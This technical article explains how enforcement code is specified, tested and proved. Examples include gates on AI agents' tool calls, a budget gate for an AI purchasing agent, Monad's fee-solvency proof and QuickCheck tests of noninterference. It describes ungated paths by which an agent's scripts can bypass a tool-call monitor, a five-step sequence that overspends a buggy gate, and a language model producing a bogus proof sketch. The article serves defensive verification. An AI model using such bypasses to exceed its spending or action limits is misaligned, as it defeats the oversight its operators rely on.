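# Formal specification and property-based testing of safety enforcement code: what tests and proofs can show

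## Enforcement layers, invariants and the ways to check them

An enforcement layer is code that receives requested actions and allows or denies each one under a policy. For example, the kernel of an operating system, the core program that shares out a computer's memory and devices, keeps each application out of the others' data. An authorization engine in a cloud service decides whether a customer may read a file. A gate in front of an AI agent (a language model that acts by calling software tools) allows some of the agent's calls and blocks the rest. A formal specification states in mathematical language what an enforcement layer must do or must never do. Property-based testing checks such a rule on many generated inputs. A team that wants more assurance than tests can give may also write a machine-checked proof, an argument in formal logic that a computer program verifies step by step.

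For example, when a phone app requests the camera, the operating system checks whether the phone's owner has granted that app permission, then either opens the camera or returns an error. A programmer can read the few lines of code that perform this check and be fairly sure they are right. It is much harder to show that no app ever gets a picture without permission, by any route and after any sequence of installs, updates, crashes and permission changes.

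### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it, so it had to assume that some user might be hostile. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the reference monitor, a design that work on AI agents still draws on. It checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a table of rights. The table has a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might access, and each cell lists the permitted operations.

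Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, to run on every reference, and to be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured". In the study's second volume, Anderson equated being small enough with being "capable of being proved to be correct". Attack exercises could not replace such a proof. Teams of friendly attackers had broken into every system they were known to have tried, but a failed attack would not have shown that a system was secure, since the team might have missed a flaw.

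GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe, failed on all three counts. The hardware checked memory references to keep each user's program within its own stretch of memory. To use a device, though, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran in a privileged mode that suspended this check, so the hardware did not check every reference. Even if the whole operating system counted as the monitor, it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Several attack exercises had also succeeded against it, so it was not tamper-proof. Anderson drew the general rule that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism, and must itself be tamper-proof and small.

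Complete mediation is the requirement that the monitor run on every reference, and testing the monitor's decisions cannot establish it. Suppose the phone saves every photo in a shared folder that all apps can read. The camera check still gives the right answer to each request it receives, but an app without permission can read the photos from the folder. Tests of the check won't reveal this fault, because the app gets the photos without going through the check.

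Real designs have had this problem. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gate for AI agents' tool calls inside an operating system kernel. Its author withdrew an earlier claim that the gate mediated all of 123 paths, and disclosed six ungated paths among the system calls, the requests a running program makes to the kernel. A gate's coverage also depends on where it sits. A gate on tool calls receives a tool's name and arguments, but if the tool is a script, the script's own actions bypass the gate. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this limit in its own monitor. *AgentBouncer* (2026) puts the check lower, at the system calls, so the kernel never executes a forbidden one.

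### Specifications and invariants

The plain-language policy "Apps need permission to use the camera" could be implemented in several ways. For example, it leaves unclear whether an app that is already filming must stop when the owner withdraws permission. A specification settles such questions because it is a precise statement of what the code must do or must never do. Its core is often an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state the system can reach. In this example, the invariant might be that every app with an open camera connection currently has camera permission.

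The usual way to prove an invariant I has two steps. The first is to prove that I holds in the starting state s₀. The second is to prove that every action preserves I, meaning that if I holds in a state s and the system can move from s to s′, then I holds in s′. It follows that I holds after any number of actions in any order.

On the phone, the invariant holds at the start because no app has a connection yet. Opening a connection preserves it because the code checks permission first, and closing one cannot break it. Withdrawing permission does break it, unless the same action also closes the app's connection. That flaw is in the settings screen, where someone testing the camera check might never look. The proof can also fail because the invariant, though true, is too weak to guarantee that it still holds after the next step. For example, if the check reads a saved copy of the permission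 table, the proof also needs the condition that the copy matches the original, and someone has to prove that too.

A proof that code satisfies an invariant does not show that the invariant was the right one. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) divided the work into four stages: find out what security a community of users needs, express it as a formal requirement, model the system, and verify that the model meets the requirement. They noted that only the verification is purely mathematical.

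### Safety, liveness and pairs of runs

Rules about what must always hold differ in the evidence needed to refute them. A run is the sequence of states that a system passes through. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defined two kinds of rule about single runs.

A safety property, in this technical sense, rules out some bad thing, such as an app receiving a picture without permission. A single run is enough to show a violation, because the bad thing happens at an identifiable point and nothing later can undo it. Formally, P is a safety property if every run that violates P has a finite beginning such that every continuation of it also violates P.

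A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that every request for the camera gets an answer. No finite observation can refute it, because the answer may still come. Formally, every finite beginning of a run can be continued so that the whole run satisfies the property. If the answer must come within two seconds, the rule becomes a safety property, because once a request has gone unanswered for two seconds, no continuation of the run can satisfy the rule.

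Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single runs is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. A specification for enforcement code needs both kinds. A layer that denies every request satisfies every rule of the form "never allow X", so the specification also needs a safety property that forbids denying what the policy permits. It needs a liveness property to rule out a layer that hangs.

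Secrecy fits neither definition, because checking it requires comparing two runs. Suppose a banking app and a game share a phone, and the game must get no information about what the owner does in the banking app. In one run, the game requests the amount of free memory and gets 412 megabytes. To check the rule, one has to compare this with a run in which the owner does something different in the banking app and everything else stays the same. If the game then gets 398 megabytes, information has leaked.

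Goguen and Meseguer stated this kind of rule as noninterference: what one group of users does with certain commands has no effect on what another group can see. Let w be a sequence of commands from all users, and let p(w) be the same sequence without those that the first group must keep hidden. Noninterference holds if, for every w and every user u in the second group,

out(w, u) = out(p(w), u)

where out is whatever the system shows u at the end of the sequence. Stated for data, the rule is that secret data has no effect on what an unauthorized observer sees.

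In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) studied the wider family of rules about sets of runs and showed how to reduce some of them to ordinary safety properties. If two runs are enough to show a violation, we can treat two copies of the system as one larger system. "Two copies with the same public inputs never show different public outputs" is a safety property of that larger system, so it can be proved with an invariant. A test can use the same idea by running the program twice, changing only the secret, and comparing the public outputs.

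### What a monitor can enforce by watching one run

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examines which rules a monitor can enforce if it observes only the current run and can respond only by stopping the program. Whether a run complies must depend on that run alone, because the monitor cannot observe other possible runs. The monitor also cannot allow a violation on the assumption that a later step will correct it, because it cannot observe future steps. Finally, it must reject any violating run after finitely many steps. Rules that meet all these conditions are safety properties, which include access control but exclude noninterference and guarantees that nobody waits forever for a resource.

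Schneider's simplest example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". Once the program reads a file, the monitor enters the second state and stops the program if it tries to send. This rule is a crude substitute for secrecy, since it also stops a program that reads a file and then sends the time of day. Schneider observed that all monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule that implies secrecy. The rule also depends on a full list of the ways a program can send a message, some of them obscure, which is the problem of complete mediation again.

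In another of his examples, once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except deliver. It cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller may do nothing. Monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, a monitor cannot enforce "nobody waits more than ten seconds", because time keeps passing after it stops the program.

Monitors with more powers can enforce a somewhat wider range of policies. *Kairos* (2026), a design for AI agents, holds an agent's proposed effects in a staging area and checks them later, whereas a simpler monitor would have to release or refuse each one immediately.

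Schneider's limits apply only to enforcement during a run. A proof done beforehand can cover all possible runs at once, so it still makes sense to prove noninterference for a kernel, even though his kind of monitor cannot enforce it.

### Tests, models and proofs

A property-based test states a general rule and checks it on many generated inputs. For the camera, a program called the generator would produce random sequences of installs, grants, withdrawals and requests, and the test would check the invariant after each step. How the generator is written determines which cases are likely to come up. Brooker and Desai (2025), in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, report that Amazon's engineers used such tests, along with simulated hardware failures, throughout the development of ShardStore, a part of the S3 storage service. A fuzz test runs a program on large amounts of semi-random input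 to find crashes or failed checks. It takes less preparation because it can start before anyone has written a specification.

Differential testing runs two versions of a system on the same inputs and compares their answers. To test a database that splits its data into separate parts, Amazon's engineers sent it many random queries and compared the results with those from the version that does not split the data. The comparison version serves as the specification, including any mistakes it contains, so the test cannot detect a fault that both versions share.

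A model is a simpler, mathematically precise version of a system that people can prove theorems about. A theorem about the model does not by itself apply to the code. Goguen and Meseguer insisted on verifying both that the design satisfies the policy and that the code satisfies the design. A refinement proof connects the specification to the code by showing that the specification allows everything the code can do, so every safety property of the specification also holds for the code.

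Secrecy may not carry over from a specification to a program that satisfies it. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a specification that lets a system output any of 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A program that always outputs the secret bit satisfies this specification but reveals the secret. The rule about two copies avoids this problem. The specification already breaks that rule, because two copies with the same public inputs can output different bits.

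The trusted computing base is everything that a proof does not cover but that must work correctly for its guarantee to hold. seL4 is an operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof. Its *What the Proofs Assume* lists parts of this base, including the hardware, some hand-written assembly code, the start-up code, and devices that can write to memory directly and so might overwrite the kernel.

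### The four parts of a claim

A claim to have tested or verified an enforcement layer should state the property, the thing checked, the inputs covered and the assumptions. If it omits any of these, it could mean many different things. For example, an advertisement might describe all four results below as "camera permissions verified".

| Method | Property | Thing checked | Inputs covered | Assumptions |
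|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzz test | The permission code never crashes | The compiled code | The inputs that the fuzzer happened to produce | The test set-up registers every crash |
| Property-based test | No app has an open camera connection without permission | The compiled code, on a test machine | The sequences that the generator happened to produce | The test reads the true state, and real phones behave like the test machine |
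| Proof about a model | The same | A mathematical model | Every sequence of actions in the model | The code behaves like the model, and the model leaves out no action that matters |
| The same proof plus a refinement proof | The same | The source code | Every sequence of actions that reaches the code | Compiler, hardware and proof checker work correctly |

These four methods can't simply be ranked from weakest to strongest, because the proof about the model covers sequences that no test will reach, while a property-based test may catch a mistake in the code that the model does not contain. None of the four establishes that there is no other way to access the camera. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which proposes rules for releasing high-risk AI actions, assumes complete mediation and the absence of other execution paths in each deployment, so whoever installs such a gate has to check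 both assumptions there.

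## A payment gate, tested and then proved

Suppose a company lets an AI agent spend up to $100 in total on supplies. Each purchase goes through a gate that keeps two counters. "Spent" is the money that has left the account, and "reserved" is the money set aside for open orders. The agent gives each payment an identifier, id. The gate offers three actions.

| Action | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
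| reserve(id, a) | a is not negative, id is new, and spent + reserved + a ≤ 100 | Record the payment as open with amount a, and add a to reserved |
| commit(id) | The payment is open | Mark it as committed, and move its amount from reserved to spent |
| cancel(id) | The payment exists and nobody has cancelled it before | Mark it as cancelled, and subtract its amount from reserved |

If the condition fails, the gate refuses the action and changes nothing.

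The condition for cancel contains a bug. Its programmer made sure that nobody can cancel a payment twice, but forgot about payments that have already gone through. Committing a payment takes its amount out of reserved, and cancelling it afterwards takes the same amount out again. Five actions are enough to exploit this:

| Action | Spent | Reserved | Spent + reserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| reserve(A, 100) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
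| commit(A) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| cancel(A) | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| reserve(B, 100) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| commit(B) | 200 | −100 | 100 |

At the fourth action the gate computes 100 − 100 + 100, gets 100, and allows the reservation. The company has now paid $200.

### A true rule that misses the bug

No test of the rule "spent plus reserved is at most 100" can fail, because even the faulty code provably satisfies it. A tester might well start with this rule, since the reserve action checks it, and the last column of the table shows that it holds at every step of the attack. To prove it, note that both counters start at zero and that every action preserves the rule. Reserve goes ahead only if the new total is at most 100, commit moves money from one counter to the other, and cancel subtracts an amount that is never negative.

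The proof is correct, but reserved can become negative, and a negative reserve offsets money that the company has paid. The company wants "spent is at most 100", and the attack breaks that rule at the fifth action. A careful test would also add up the payments independently, for example from a test account's statement, in case a bug corrupts the gate's own counter.

It is easy to write rules that are too weak. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues illustrate the method with a test that a sorting function returns its numbers in ascending order. A function that always returned an empty list would pass. Rules can also be too strict. The team built an AI agent that reads code, guesses what rules it should satisfy and writes the tests. One of its rules required a function that computes the date of Easter to always return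 a Sunday. The function broke this rule for some years in the Julian calendar, and its maintainers replied that this was intended. The team reviewed 50 of the agent's 984 bug reports by hand and found that 56% of those described real bugs.

### Generators and shrinking

Property-based testing owes much of its present form to QuickCheck (Claessen and Hughes, 2000), a tool for the programming language Haskell, written as a single module of about 300 lines. The programmer writes a rule as a function, and the tool tries it on 100 random inputs, or more on request, and prints any input that breaks it. Claessen and Hughes thought random testing was meaningless to discuss without saying how the inputs are distributed, so they let the programmer write the generator that produces them.

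For the payment gate, an input is a sequence of actions, and the choice of identifiers matters most. If the generator draws each identifier at random from all 2³² 32-bit numbers, then after a test has committed a payment, the chance that any of a million random cancels hits that payment is about 10⁶/2³², or 1 in 4,300. Nearly all of the cancels test only that the gate refuses to cancel payments that don't exist.

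Now let the generator draw identifiers from a pool of three. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that it picks each of the three actions equally often and that every amount is 100. A test of five random actions then overpays with probability

1/3 × 1/9 × 1/9 × 2/9 × 1/9 = 2/19,683,

or about 1 in 9,800. The first action must be a reserve, with any identifier. The second must be a commit of that same payment, which takes the right action (1/3) and the right identifier (1/3), and likewise for the cancel. The fourth must be a reserve with one of the two unused identifiers, and the fifth must commit it. A million such tests would contain about a hundred overpayments. Longer tests do better still, because harmless actions can come in between.

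If the pool has only three identifiers, no test can reach a bug that needs four separate payments, so a good generator varies the size of the pool. It must also choose amounts carefully, because if it drew them from all 32-bit numbers, the gate would refuse almost every reservation as too large.

Claessen and Hughes had the same problem when they tested a program for unification, which looks for variable values that make two expressions equal. Randomly chosen names would almost never have matched, so they drew names from a small pool. Even so, in over 95% of the test cases that counted, one of the two expressions was just a variable, which makes the task trivial. All tests passed, and they warned of a "false sense of security". With a generator that built pairs likely to match, trivial cases fell to 20–25%. Researchers have since planted bugs in a machine that tracks secret data to measure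 how much generators differ.

QuickCheck can count how often a test uses each kind of input if the programmer requests it. For the payment gate, the useful count is the number of attempts to cancel a committed payment. If that count is zero after a million tests, the generator needs to be improved, whatever the test results were.

A random test that fails may contain forty actions of which only five matter. Shrinking removes the rest automatically. The tool deletes part of the failing input and runs the test again. If the test still fails, the tool continues from the shorter version, and it stops when any further deletion would make the test pass. In the 2000 paper, shrinking was an extension by a user, Andy Gill, and newer versions of QuickCheck included it. Hughes (2007), in *QuickCheck Testing for Fun and Profit*, applied it to random sequences of commands for a registry of running processes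 in the language Erlang. The programmer's specification was a simple state machine that tracked what the registry should contain. One failing sequence of 41 commands shrank to a single command, which tried to remove a name that nobody had registered. The registry correctly raised an error, but the specification had omitted this case.

A failing test of the payment gate would shrink to the five actions in the table, because the overpayment disappears if any one of them is missing. The tool can also shrink the amounts. It might stop at a first payment of 1 and a second of 100, for a total of 101, which shows that the attack works with any first payment above zero. Hughes points out that shrinking doesn't always find the shortest failure, since it only simplifies the failure it started from.

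### The failure rate after N passed tests

Suppose the programmer repairs the gate, so that cancel works only on open payments, and the new version passes N random tests. Let p be the unknown probability that a single test fails. If the tests are independent, the probability that all N pass is (1 − p)ᴺ. To get an upper bound on p at 95% confidence, Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, looks for the largest p that would still give N passes with a probability of 5%:

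(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/N. After a million passed tests, the bound is three failures per million. If the true failure rate were higher, the chance of a million passes in a row would be less than 5%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The p in this formula depends on the generator as much as on the gate. Take the faulty gate again, with identifiers drawn from all 32-bit numbers. Five random actions make the gate overpay with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻³², because three of them have to hit an identifier by chance. A million tests would pass, and the bound of three in a million would be correct. An attacker who knows the bug would still succeed every time, because the attacker chooses the five actions instead of drawing them at random. Claessen and Hughes note that statistical conclusions about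 the time between failures are possible when the test data match the real use of a system. Random tests don't match the real use of a security gate, which includes people looking for the rare input that defeats it.

Fuzz tests raise the same question. *STADS* (2018) treats fuzzing like a biologist's search for new species, where a species might be a path through the program. It estimates the probability that the next input will discover a new species, which gives an upper bound on the probability that the input will reveal a new vulnerability. After 100 hours of one campaign that had found no crashes, a simple version of the estimate was about 2 in 100 million, which again applies only to the next input from the same fuzzer.

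*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that fuzzing cannot be used to estimate how many bugs are left in the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by catching two samples and counting the fish that appear in both. It is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability, and the two samples are not statistically independent. The paper concludes that fuzzing gives little or no evidence about what remains undiscovered, and it extends this conclusion to program verification. That extension seems too strong for vulnerabilities that would violate the proved property, since a sound proof excludes them under the stated assumptions, but it is fair for all other vulnerabilities.

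### Proving the repaired gate

A proof has to cover every sequence of actions, including the ones an attacker would choose. The rule "spent is at most 100" is too weak to prove by checking that each action preserves it. Reserve and cancel don't change spent, but commit adds the payment's amount a, so the proof needs spent + a ≤ 100, which does not follow from spent ≤ 100. For example, if spent is 100, reserved is 0 and there is an open payment of 50, the rule holds, but a commit raises spent to 150.

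The repaired gate can never reach that state. But the rule "spent is at most 100" does not exclude an open payment of 50 with nothing reserved for it, so the rule is too weak to prove by itself, even though it is true of the repaired gate. The proof needs an inductive invariant that implies the company's rule. If such an invariant holds before a step, it also holds after it.

The failed step suggests what to add. After a commit, spent stays within the limit if the gate had counted the amount beforehand, which leads to spent + reserved ≤ 100. The faulty gate satisfied that condition too, so it can't be enough. The missing piece is a link between the counter called reserved and the payments that are really open. The full invariant has four parts:

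1. Each identifier belongs to at most one payment.
2. No open payment has a negative amount.
3. Reserved equals the sum of the amounts of all open payments.
4. Spent plus reserved is at most 100.

These parts imply the company's rule. By parts 2 and 3, reserved is a sum of non-negative numbers, so it is at least zero. By part 4, spent is at most 100 minus reserved, so it is at most 100.

We still have to check the start and the three actions. At the start there are no payments and both counters are zero, so all four parts hold.

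When the gate allows reserve(id, a), the identifier is new and a is not negative, so parts 1 and 2 hold. The action adds a to both reserved and the sum of the open payments, so part 3 still holds. Part 4 holds because it is the condition the gate has just checked.

When the gate allows commit(id), the payment is open with some amount a. After the commit it is no longer open, so the sum of the open payments falls by a, and so does reserved. Spent rises by a, which leaves the total in part 4 unchanged.

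When the repaired gate allows cancel(id), the payment is open as well. Both reserved and the sum of the open payments fall by a, while spent stays the same, so the total in part 4 cannot rise.

A refused action changes nothing. The invariant therefore holds after any sequence of actions, of any length, with any identifiers and amounts.

The same proof attempt fails for the faulty gate at cancel. Cancelling a payment that is already committed lowers reserved by a but leaves the sum of open payments unchanged, because that sum doesn't include committed payments. Part 3 then no longer holds, and the person writing the proof can see the bug in the case that fails.

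The company's rule would hold even without part 1, but a different fault could occur. Suppose the gate accepted the same identifier twice, first for an open payment of 30 and then for one of 50, and the second record replaced the first. Reserved would rise to 80 although only 50 was open, and the extra 30 would stay blocked permanently. The gate would never overpay, but it would start to refuse purchases that the policy permits. The proof also excludes this fault, because part 3 requires equality.

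The stronger invariant also makes a better test. A test that checks part 3 after every action detects the bug at the first wrong cancel, without needing an overpayment. With three identifiers, the probability that the first three random actions reserve, commit and cancel the same payment is 1/3 × 1/9 × 1/9, or 1 in 243. That is about forty times the probability that five random actions lead to an overpayment.

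### Two requests at once

Suppose the repaired gate is running on a server, nothing is spent or reserved, and two requests for $60 arrive at the same moment. The server handles them in parallel. For the first request, the gate reads the counters and calculates that 0 + 0 + 60 is at most 100. Before it updates the counters, it reads the same values for the second request and gets the same result. The gate allows both requests, and the company pays $120.

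The proof contains no error, but it assumes that each action is a single step, with nothing happening between the check and the update. That assumption is false on this server. Property-based tests that run one action after another miss the fault for the same reason. The usual fix is a lock, which makes the second request wait until the first has finished. The proof then applies, provided the lock works and every copy of the gate uses the same lock and counters.

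Tests can look for such faults too. According to its Stackage page, the Haskell library *quickcheck-state-machine* lets a programmer reuse the model written for sequential tests to test for race conditions, which are faults that depend on the timing of parallel actions. For the payment gate, such a test would send both requests together and check whether handling them one after the other, in either order, could have produced the same two answers. The gate should refuse the second request in either order, so two approvals reveal the bug.

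### Reserved balances on the Monad blockchain

Monad is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep in agreement, and its software faces a similar problem. Users pay a fee in its currency, MON, for every transaction. To save time, one part of the software, called consensus, puts transactions into blocks before another part, called execution, has run the earlier ones. Consensus therefore works with old balances. *Reserve Balance for Asynchronous Execution in EVM* gives an example in which consensus is checking block 4 but has only the balances after block 1, when Alice had 11 coins. Her new transaction sends 10 coins and costs a fee of 1, but she may already have spent all her coins in block 2.

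If the gate mistakenly admits a transaction whose sender can't pay the fee when it runs, execution of the block aborts and the chain halts, according to a 2026 account of the verification work by Category Labs, which develops the software. A violation of a similar property stopped another blockchain, Sui, in May 2026.

Monad solves this by reserving part of each balance for fees, 10 MON according to its *Reserve balance* page. Consensus accepts transactions from an account only while their fees fit within this reserve, or within the account's last known balance if that is lower. Execution reverts any transaction that would use the reserve for anything except fees, though an exception lets some users empty their accounts. Category Labs set out to prove fee solvency, meaning that every transaction consensus accepts can pay its fee when it is executed.

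The engineers started the proof from a design document, before anyone had written the code. They used Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, and found a bug within a few weeks. In the design, execution checked only the balance of the account that had sent the transaction. But if Alice has delegated her account to a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain, a transaction from Bob can call that program and move all her money elsewhere. The check would miss this because it covers only Bob's balance. Alice then could not pay the fee for her own next transaction, which consensus might already have accepted. The corrected design checks every account whose balance has changed, except smart contracts. The whole proof about the model took four person-weeks in July 2025.

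Category Labs' *Appendix* first gives the obvious theorem, that if consensus accepts a list of transactions, execution can run the whole list without meeting an unpaid fee. The main theorem adds that once execution has finished the first block, the rest of the list remains acceptable in the new state. The proof needs this addition because the chain keeps growing. Consensus will check new transactions against the new balances, and the transactions still waiting must also be acceptable under those balances.

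The argument then goes through the list one transaction at a time, as the payment gate argument went through the actions. One lemma states that the first transaction in an accepted list can pay its fee. Another states that consensus would still accept the remaining transactions after the first has run. The second lemma holds because consensus keeps a pessimistic estimate of each sender's remaining reserve, and the actual reserve after execution is never lower than that estimate.

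The theorem rests on seven assumptions about how the core of the execution software changes balances and delegations. One is that a transaction cannot lower the balance of an account that did not send it, unless that account is delegated or is a smart contract. This would be false if a balance could grow past 2²⁵⁶ and wrap around to a small number, but the total supply of coins should prevent this. Software that reverted every transaction and charged only the fee would also satisfy fee solvency. An internal review later found that execution was reverting some transactions unnecessarily, and Category Labs concluded that it should also have proved that execution reverts a transaction only if some acceptable future transaction could otherwise fail to pay.

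The most instructive bug came after the proof about the model was complete. The software runs many transactions in parallel on the assumption that they won't interfere with each other. It records the balances each transaction relied on, and reruns the transaction if an earlier one changed any of them. Another feature had just loosened these records, so that a transaction that only needs a balance of at least 1 MON doesn't have to rerun when the balance drops from 100 to 99. The engineers writing the reserve check in C++ did not know that their code now had to record what it relied on. With some timings, the check used an outdated balance and let a transaction through. One computer on the test network crashed because a transaction could not pay its fee. Category Labs fixed the bug long before the public launch.

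The model could not have revealed this bug, because it runs transactions one after another. Category Labs thinks a proof connecting the C++ function to the model would have revealed it, since the specification for that proof rules the bug out. The specification also helped without a proof. In June 2026 the company gave the faulty code and the design document to the language model Claude Opus 4.8, which failed to find the bug in repeated trials. When the engineers then gave Claude the function's formal specification, it first produced a bogus proof sketch, but it found the bug once they explicitly asked for a counterexample. They now ask for counterexamples before proofs, because an AI agent can spend days trying to prove a false statement.

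Category Labs later proved that the C++ function is equivalent to the model, but it has not done so for the consensus half of the mechanism, which is written in Rust.

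## Random tests of a machine that tracks secret data

For the payment gate, the choice of generator decided whether random tests had a realistic chance of finding the bug. *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (2013) measured how much such choices matter for a more realistic enforcement layer. Hriţcu, Hughes and colleagues designed a small abstract machine, a simplified computer that labels every number as secret or public and must stop secrets from influencing public results. They planted bugs in its rules one at a time and timed how long QuickCheck took to find each. Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues (2014) extended the experiments to a larger machine in a longer paper with the same title.

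### The machine and its labels

The machine has a memory, which is a numbered row of cells, and a stack, which is a pile of numbers. Most instructions take their inputs from the stack. Push puts a number on top of the stack, and Pop removes the top number. Add replaces the top two numbers with their sum. Load replaces the address on top of the stack with the content of the memory cell at that address. Store takes an address and a number from the stack and writes the number into the cell at that address. Noop does nothing, and Halt ends the run.

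At the start, every memory cell holds a public 0 and the stack is empty, so the only secrets are numbers in the program's Push instructions. The machine updates the labels as it computes and stops the program if an instruction would leak a secret. An observer sees the final memory, including all labels, but not the values of secret numbers.

The label rules are easy to get wrong. Suppose a program stores a public 1 at a secret address. If the number keeps its public label, anyone who sees which cell changed learns the address. Labelling the number as secret doesn't help, because the observer can see which cell now has a secret label. The correct rule stops any program that tries to overwrite a public cell through a secret address. QuickCheck exposed both wrong versions of the rule with programs of only four instructions.

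### A test with two runs

To test noninterference, QuickCheck needs two programs that differ only in their secrets. The generator builds one program at random, copies it, and replaces the secret numbers in the copy, because two programs generated independently would almost never have matching public parts. The test runs both programs and compares the final memories. Two numbers count as the same if both are secret, or if both are public and equal.

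One of the planted bugs made Add label every sum as public. QuickCheck found this pair of runs, in which the memory has a single cell with address 0:

| Instruction | Stack in run 1 (top first) | Stack in run 2 (top first) | Memory in run 1 | Memory in run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a secret number | 0 secret | 1 secret | 0 public | 0 public |
| Push a public 0 | 0 public, 0 secret | 0 public, 1 secret | 0 public | 0 public |
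| Add | 0 public | 1 public | 0 public | 0 public |
| Push a public 0 | 0 public, 0 public | 0 public, 1 public | 0 public | 0 public |
| Store | empty | empty | 0 public | 1 public |
| Halt | empty | empty | 0 public | 1 public |

The secret loses its label at the third instruction, and the rest of the program copies it into memory, where the observer can read it. Under the correct rule, a sum is labeled secret if either input is. The memory cell would then hold a number labeled secret in both runs, and the test would pass.

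Shrinking also has to work on pairs of programs. If the tool deletes an instruction from one program, it must delete the same instruction from the other, or the two would differ in more than their secrets. One bug made Push label every number as public. The random programs that failed because of it usually had 20 to 40 instructions, and shrinking reduced them to four.

The test discards a pair unless both runs reach a Halt instruction. Even on the correct machine, a program may halt if a secret is 0 and crash if it is 1, which reveals the secret to anyone who can see the crash. The researchers chose a common version of noninterference that permits such leaks, so none of their tests checks for them.

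### Five generators and six bugs

The researchers planted six bugs and gave each generator up to five minutes per bug. The simplest generator picked 20 to 50 instructions with equal odds. Its programs completed 0.47 instructions on average, and 74% of them crashed because an instruction needed a number that wasn't on the stack. QuickCheck discarded 79% of the tests.

Choosing Push and Halt more often raised the average run to 2.7 instructions. The next improvement was to insert groups of instructions that make sense together, such as pushing a number, pushing a valid address and then storing. Another was to prefer numbers that are valid addresses. The best generator ran each program while building it. It picked an instruction that would not crash the machine in its current state, executed it, and repeated this from the new state. These programs ran for 11.6 instructions on average, and QuickCheck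 discarded only 4% of the tests.

The table gives the average time to find each bug, in milliseconds.

| Planted bug | Equal odds | More Push and Halt | Groups | Groups and valid addresses | Built while running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add labels every sum public | 83,247 | 5,344 | 562 | 30 | 0.9 |
| Push labels every number public | 3,553 | 309 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Load ignores the label of the address | missed | missed | 73,116 | 2,259 | 4 |
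| Store does not pass on the label of a secret address | missed | missed | 38,036 | 32,227 | 1,234 |
| Store lets a secret address overwrite a public cell | 47,366 | 1,714 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Store labels every stored number public | 7,660 | 426 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.02 |

The best generator found the Add bug about 96,000 times faster than the simplest one, although it ran 3,284 tests per second and the simplest ran 24,129.

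The Load bug shows that passing many tests may mean little. At its average speed, the simplest generator ran about seven million tests in five minutes without finding the bug. Even counting only the fifth that QuickCheck did not discard, the 3/N formula puts the failure rate below about two per million. That bound is correct for this generator, but the best generator found the same bug in about 13 tests.

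The best generator had the most trouble finding the bug in which Store does not pass on the label of a secret address. This faulty Store still blocks writes to a public cell through a secret address, so a program that exposes the bug must first put secrets into two different cells. It must then store a public number at a secret address that points to one of these cells in the first run and to the other in the second. That takes at least ten instructions, and a random program rarely contains all of them in a working order.

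### From final results to single steps

The researchers then added instructions for jumping to another part of the program and for calling subroutines. A jump can leak a secret even if no instruction copies it. Suppose a secret number determines where the program jumps. With one value, the program jumps to instructions that store a 1 in memory, and with another it jumps straight to Halt, so the final memory reveals which way it went. To prevent this, the machine also labels its current position in the program, and this label becomes secret after a jump to a secret address.

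They tested this machine with 14 planted bugs. Even when the test programs were built as they ran, comparing final memories missed one bug and took 69 seconds on average to find another. The missed bug let Pop delete a return address, the stack entry that records where the program continues after a subroutine. QuickCheck needs a longer time limit to find this bug by comparing final memories, and the failing program it reported has 11 instructions and two nested calls.

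A leak often happens many steps before it reaches the final memory, if it ever does. The researchers therefore made the test stricter in stages:

| What the test compares | Starting states | Time to find the Pop bug | Average for all 14 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final memories | Empty stack, zeros in memory | missed | no average |
| Final memories, stacks and positions | Empty stack, zeros in memory | 52 s | 6.8 s |
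| Final memories, stacks and positions | Random stack and memory | 16 s | 1.5 s |
| The same after every step at a public position | Random stack and memory | 1.8 s | 0.22 s |
| The states after a single step | Any state | 0.03 s | 0.19 s |
| The states after a single step | Any very small state | 0.0004 s | 0.002 s |

The single-step test generates two states that look the same to the observer, executes one instruction in each, and checks that the results still look the same. Extra conditions cover steps at a secret position, where the two runs may be executing different instructions. The test checks the inductive step of a proof on random states instead of proving it for all states. With very small states, it found each of the 14 bugs in less than 20 milliseconds on average. In the smaller payment gate example, the stronger invariant likewise exposed the bug without an overpayment.

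The stricter test requires a precise definition of which states look the same. At a secret position, the right definition compares only the parts of the stacks from the topmost public return address downwards. Ignoring the stacks would be too loose, because the two runs may later return to different places, and comparing the whole stacks would be too strict, because the correct machine would fail the test. Hriţcu and colleagues expected finding such conditions to be the most creative part of a full security proof. They also had to prove that the single-step property implies the original one.

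Starting from arbitrary states carries two further risks. The machine may be unable to reach some of them, so the test could report failures that cannot occur in practice, although this did not happen with the simple machine. States can also be too small to reveal a bug. For example, the single-step test always misses one of the 14 bugs if the program has only one instruction.

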